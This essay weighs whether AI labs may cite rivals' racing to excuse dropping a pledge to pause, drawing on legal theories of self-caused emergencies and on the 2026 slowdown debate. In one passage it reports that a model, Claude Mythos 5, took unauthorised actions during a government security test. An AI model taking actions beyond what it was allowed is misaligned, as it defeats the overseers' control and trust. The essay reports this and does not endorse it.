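The labs' argument has the same structure as the kidnapper's. If one lab pauses, less careful labs that will not pause will take the lead, so the first lab should not pause either. An academic can make this argument without embarrassment, but a lab that makes it has to explain what it did to make its rivals hurry.

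A single lab has a better excuse than the kidnapper, who could return the child today. The lab can't stop its rivals by stopping itself, and much of what it did to cause the race is in the past. The excuse is weaker for the labs as a group. Suppose three labs each say they would pause if the other two did. Each may be right that the others will carry on. But if all three make this argument together, they are saying that they can't pause because they themselves will carry on. They would need to point to an obstacle outside the group, such as competition law or a fourth lab in another country.

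An argument can fail the test and still be right. Cohen concluded that such an argument may justify a policy, but not "comprehensively", because the behaviour that makes the policy necessary is itself unjustified. He noted that laws against crime fail in the same way, since we need them only because some people behave badly. Nobody takes that as a reason to repeal them. In his kidnapping example, the parents should often pay the ransom. Similarly, a lab with an embarrassing history may still be right about what it should do next.

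### Burning a field to save a town

A similar problem arises in criminal law. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, describes a camper whose defective exhaust starts a forest fire and who burns a field to stop it spreading. Burning someone's field is normally a crime, but the law generally allows it to prevent a greater harm. When Robinson wrote, several American states denied that defence to anyone who had contributed to the emergency, even if they were not at fault.

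Robinson thought this was perverse. If the fire threatens a town, society wants somebody to burn the field, whoever started the fire. Under the strict rule, the camper has less reason to burn it. A neighbour who helped him would be justified, but he would not, and the field's owner could lawfully stop the camper.

His alternative was to let the camper keep his defence for burning the field, but hold him separately responsible for making it necessary. That responsibility would depend on the camper's state of mind when he caused the forest fire. If he started it to destroy his enemy's farm, he would be guilty of destroying the farm intentionally. If he only knew there was a risk of destroying it, he would be guilty of doing so recklessly. If he had no reason to expect it, he would answer only for whatever offence he committed in starting the fire.

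Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that most criminal theorists favour an approach like this, although the law mostly bars the defence. Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One’s Defense*, doesn't think there is even a theoretical problem. A person can be culpable at the earlier moment and blameless at the later one, and neither judgment affects the other.

On this approach, we would judge Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause by the situation in February 2026, and separately judge its earlier releases by what it expected when it made them. Robinson distinguished risking an emergency from risking what you later do because of it. So we would need to ask whether a lab had reason to expect that its rivals' hurry would lead it to loosen a pledge, not just whether it expected them to hurry.

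OpenAI could hardly have expected that in November 2022, when it had not yet published its safety framework. Anthropic has a weaker case for its releases since October 2024, when it added the footnote about rivals to its policy, because the footnote shows that it had foreseen lowering its safeguards in response to rivals. Anthropic can still argue that the releases were worth the risk.

Robinson's approach has a gap when we apply it to the labs, because a court can punish the camper for starting the fire, but no law punishes a lab for speeding up its rivals. If we only allow the lab its defence, we don't hold it responsible for its part in the race.

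### Would a lone pause do harm?

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pledge was that pausing alone would leave the least careful developers in the lead. This is more a justification than an excuse, because it doesn't depend on pausing being a hardship for the lab. A lab whose donor covered its costs and whose staff were happy to wait would lose nothing by pausing, but it could still argue that its absence would make the world less safe. A lab that says its investors would leave is offering an excuse, and its own part in the race greatly weakens that excuse.

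The safety argument may not be sound, but if it is, the bar should not defeat it, for the same reason that the careless driver should go to the hospital.

Roger Dearnaley gives illustrative numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely.

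The comparison leaves out that Anthropic might not get there first even if it stays, and that its presence makes everyone hurry. If it has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying raises the overall chance of success from 60% to about 67%. But if the extra hurry lowers the chance of success by more than about 7 points, Anthropic would do more good by leaving. Nobody knows the true figures, but a lab that relies on this argument has to address the extra hurry, because its own presence causes it.

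The length of the pause matters too. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lab that stopped for two years would almost certainly fall behind, while one with a three-month lead that stopped for six weeks might lose half of it.

Labs managed several short stops in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Earlier in the year, from February to June, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos-class models from general release while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

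Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei's estimate that by delaying, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic thought that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. So a careful lab can delay a dangerous capability but probably can't prevent it. The delay was still useful because it let a small group of partners use the models for cyber defence before anyone else had them.

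The case against a long pause is stronger, particularly because of China. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers both fear ceding the lead. OpenAI's launches did little to create the rivalry between the American and Chinese governments, so the charge of self-induced change applies less to this part of the argument.

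Even so, a lab that makes the argument is judging its own case. Saunders, in an essay on principles for the race to build AGI, recommends asking what rules would be good for anyone in a similar situation to adopt, partly to guard against "hubristic self-delusion". If every lab may loosen its pledges when it thinks itself more careful than its rivals, most of them probably will. A flat prohibition on loosening pledges would work well if every lab obeyed it, but badly if only the most careful one did. It seems better to allow the argument but require the lab to prove it, accounting for how its own releases affect everyone else.

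### The race to the top

Anthropic also claims to do some good by staying in the race. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". He writes that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

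Amodei thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, and admits that leading also speeds up the field. He therefore accepts that Anthropic helps to make its own premise true, but argues that the safety practices it spreads outweigh the speed it adds. The kidnapper has no such justification. There is some evidence that the practices spread, since other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. It is much harder to measure whether they outweigh the added speed.

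Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this is possible to some extent.

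Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, made a more detailed complaint in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the complaint's nine items, which include deals for $500 billion in computing power, an in-house chip team, and Anthropic's use of Claude to lead 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also cited the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Rivals can see from all of these that Anthropic intends to stay ahead, which makes them less likely to slow down.

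Amodei replied that the investments were ordinary business and came before his call for a slowdown. That's true, but it doesn't help him much here, because self-induced change is mostly about ordinary business that a company did before it needed the excuse. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better, including the remark about second place.

He also listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and building biological safeguards so strict that rivals used them as a selling point against Anthropic. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. Most of these decisions have little to do with how fast its rivals feel they must move, though holding back Mythos may be an exception.

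### What a lab owes instead

Under Article 27 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state that had a good reason to set an obligation aside must comply with it again "if and to the extent that" the reason no longer exists. The article leaves open whether the state must pay compensation for any material loss.

Suppose a flood forces a state to close two canal locks it had promised to keep open. If one lock is safe again after a month, the state has to reopen it without waiting for the other. The shipping companies may have a claim for the lost month, though Article 27 doesn't guarantee that they will win.

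Strictly speaking, Article 27 does not apply to a state that contributed substantially to an emergency, because the contribution test bars that state from pleading necessity. Robinson's approach would let such a state act to prevent the greater harm. It would then be odd to ask less of that state than of one that had done nothing to cause the emergency, since the case for compensation is, if anything, stronger.

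A lab cannot easily compensate the public for breaking its pledge, so most of what it owes has to take other forms. It should be open about the risks, because employees, customers and governments made plans assuming it would pause. It should also accept outside checks, because it is relying on its own judgment that a pause would do harm.

A lab that helped start the race should also work to end it. Robinson mentions a provision of the Model Penal Code, an influential draft of American criminal law, under which anyone who starts a fire and knows it is endangering lives commits an offence if they don't take reasonable steps to put it out. A lab that merely adapts to the race is a bit like a camper who starts a fire, burns a firebreak, and leaves without trying to put the fire out.

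Finally, the lab should resume the pledge as far as conditions allow. For example, if all the leading labs strongly protected one class of models against theft, a lab could restore its pledge for that class while they continued to compete over everything else.

Compensation may still matter if something goes wrong. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Such liability would help the victims of an accident, but not the engineer who took the lower salary.

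### Openness and the November statement

Anthropic did fairly well on openness. It announced that it was dropping the pledge, published its reasons, and has released long reports on the risks of its models. But in November 2026, around the time of its public share offering, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it quietly weakened its pledges and raced to build the technology it warned about.

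The signatories include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, and the philosophers R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny, who have written together about promises. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite but fits the 2024 footnote fairly well. The signatories mainly object to Anthropic being the one to offer this justification. They do not try to show that pausing alone would have made anyone safer, so their statement does not refute the justification itself, but they have a good point about reliance. A company that attracts staff and money by promising caution owes more to the people who believed it than a rival that never made such a promise does.

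### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

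Many of these people were helping to make that premise true, but unlike the kidnapper, they were asking for help in making it false. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not yet call for a change of pace. At least one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wanted more, and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

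Alaga and Schuett had already proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate pauses when a model fails. Amodei explains the delay by saying that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. That may be right about research, but since then the labs have taken on many of the investors and commitments that now make it hard to slow down.

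In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slower pace and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

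Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Their agreement makes it harder for any of the four to claim that its rivals would never slow down, but it was easy to give. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. He adds that the stock market was putting pressure on them not to slow down. AI shares fell that week, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

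Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei had warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Labs can fairly cite that legal risk when asked why they don't simply agree to stop, but not when asked to be more open or to support a law, because a lab can do either without making a deal with its rivals.

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. Calvin's list included a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress and that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei argued that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

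Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Amodei replied in August that it depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down the most advanced companies (Fortune, 2026). If so, Anthropic is at least asking for a burden that it would share.

### Evaluators and delays

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens large fines. He expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desks will eventually apply to join them.

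Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. The pledge to pause gives him good reason to think so. Amodei's second essay answers part of this criticism by calling for a law that would include embedded evaluators. Until there is such a law, Anthropic can decide how long the evaluators stay.

In the most concrete step, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would wait longer if necessary. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research on making future models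 more capable.

Some readers were suspicious. One, under the name Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would use the pause to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is real, which is the sort of question an embedded evaluator could answer.

If the delay is real, it comes close to the partial resumption that Article 27 would require. Anthropic decided that its safeguards weren't good enough for the next model and waited, roughly as it had promised in 2023. It waited without any agreement from its rivals. But Amodei describes these measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time, so nobody can yet hold the company to the next delay.
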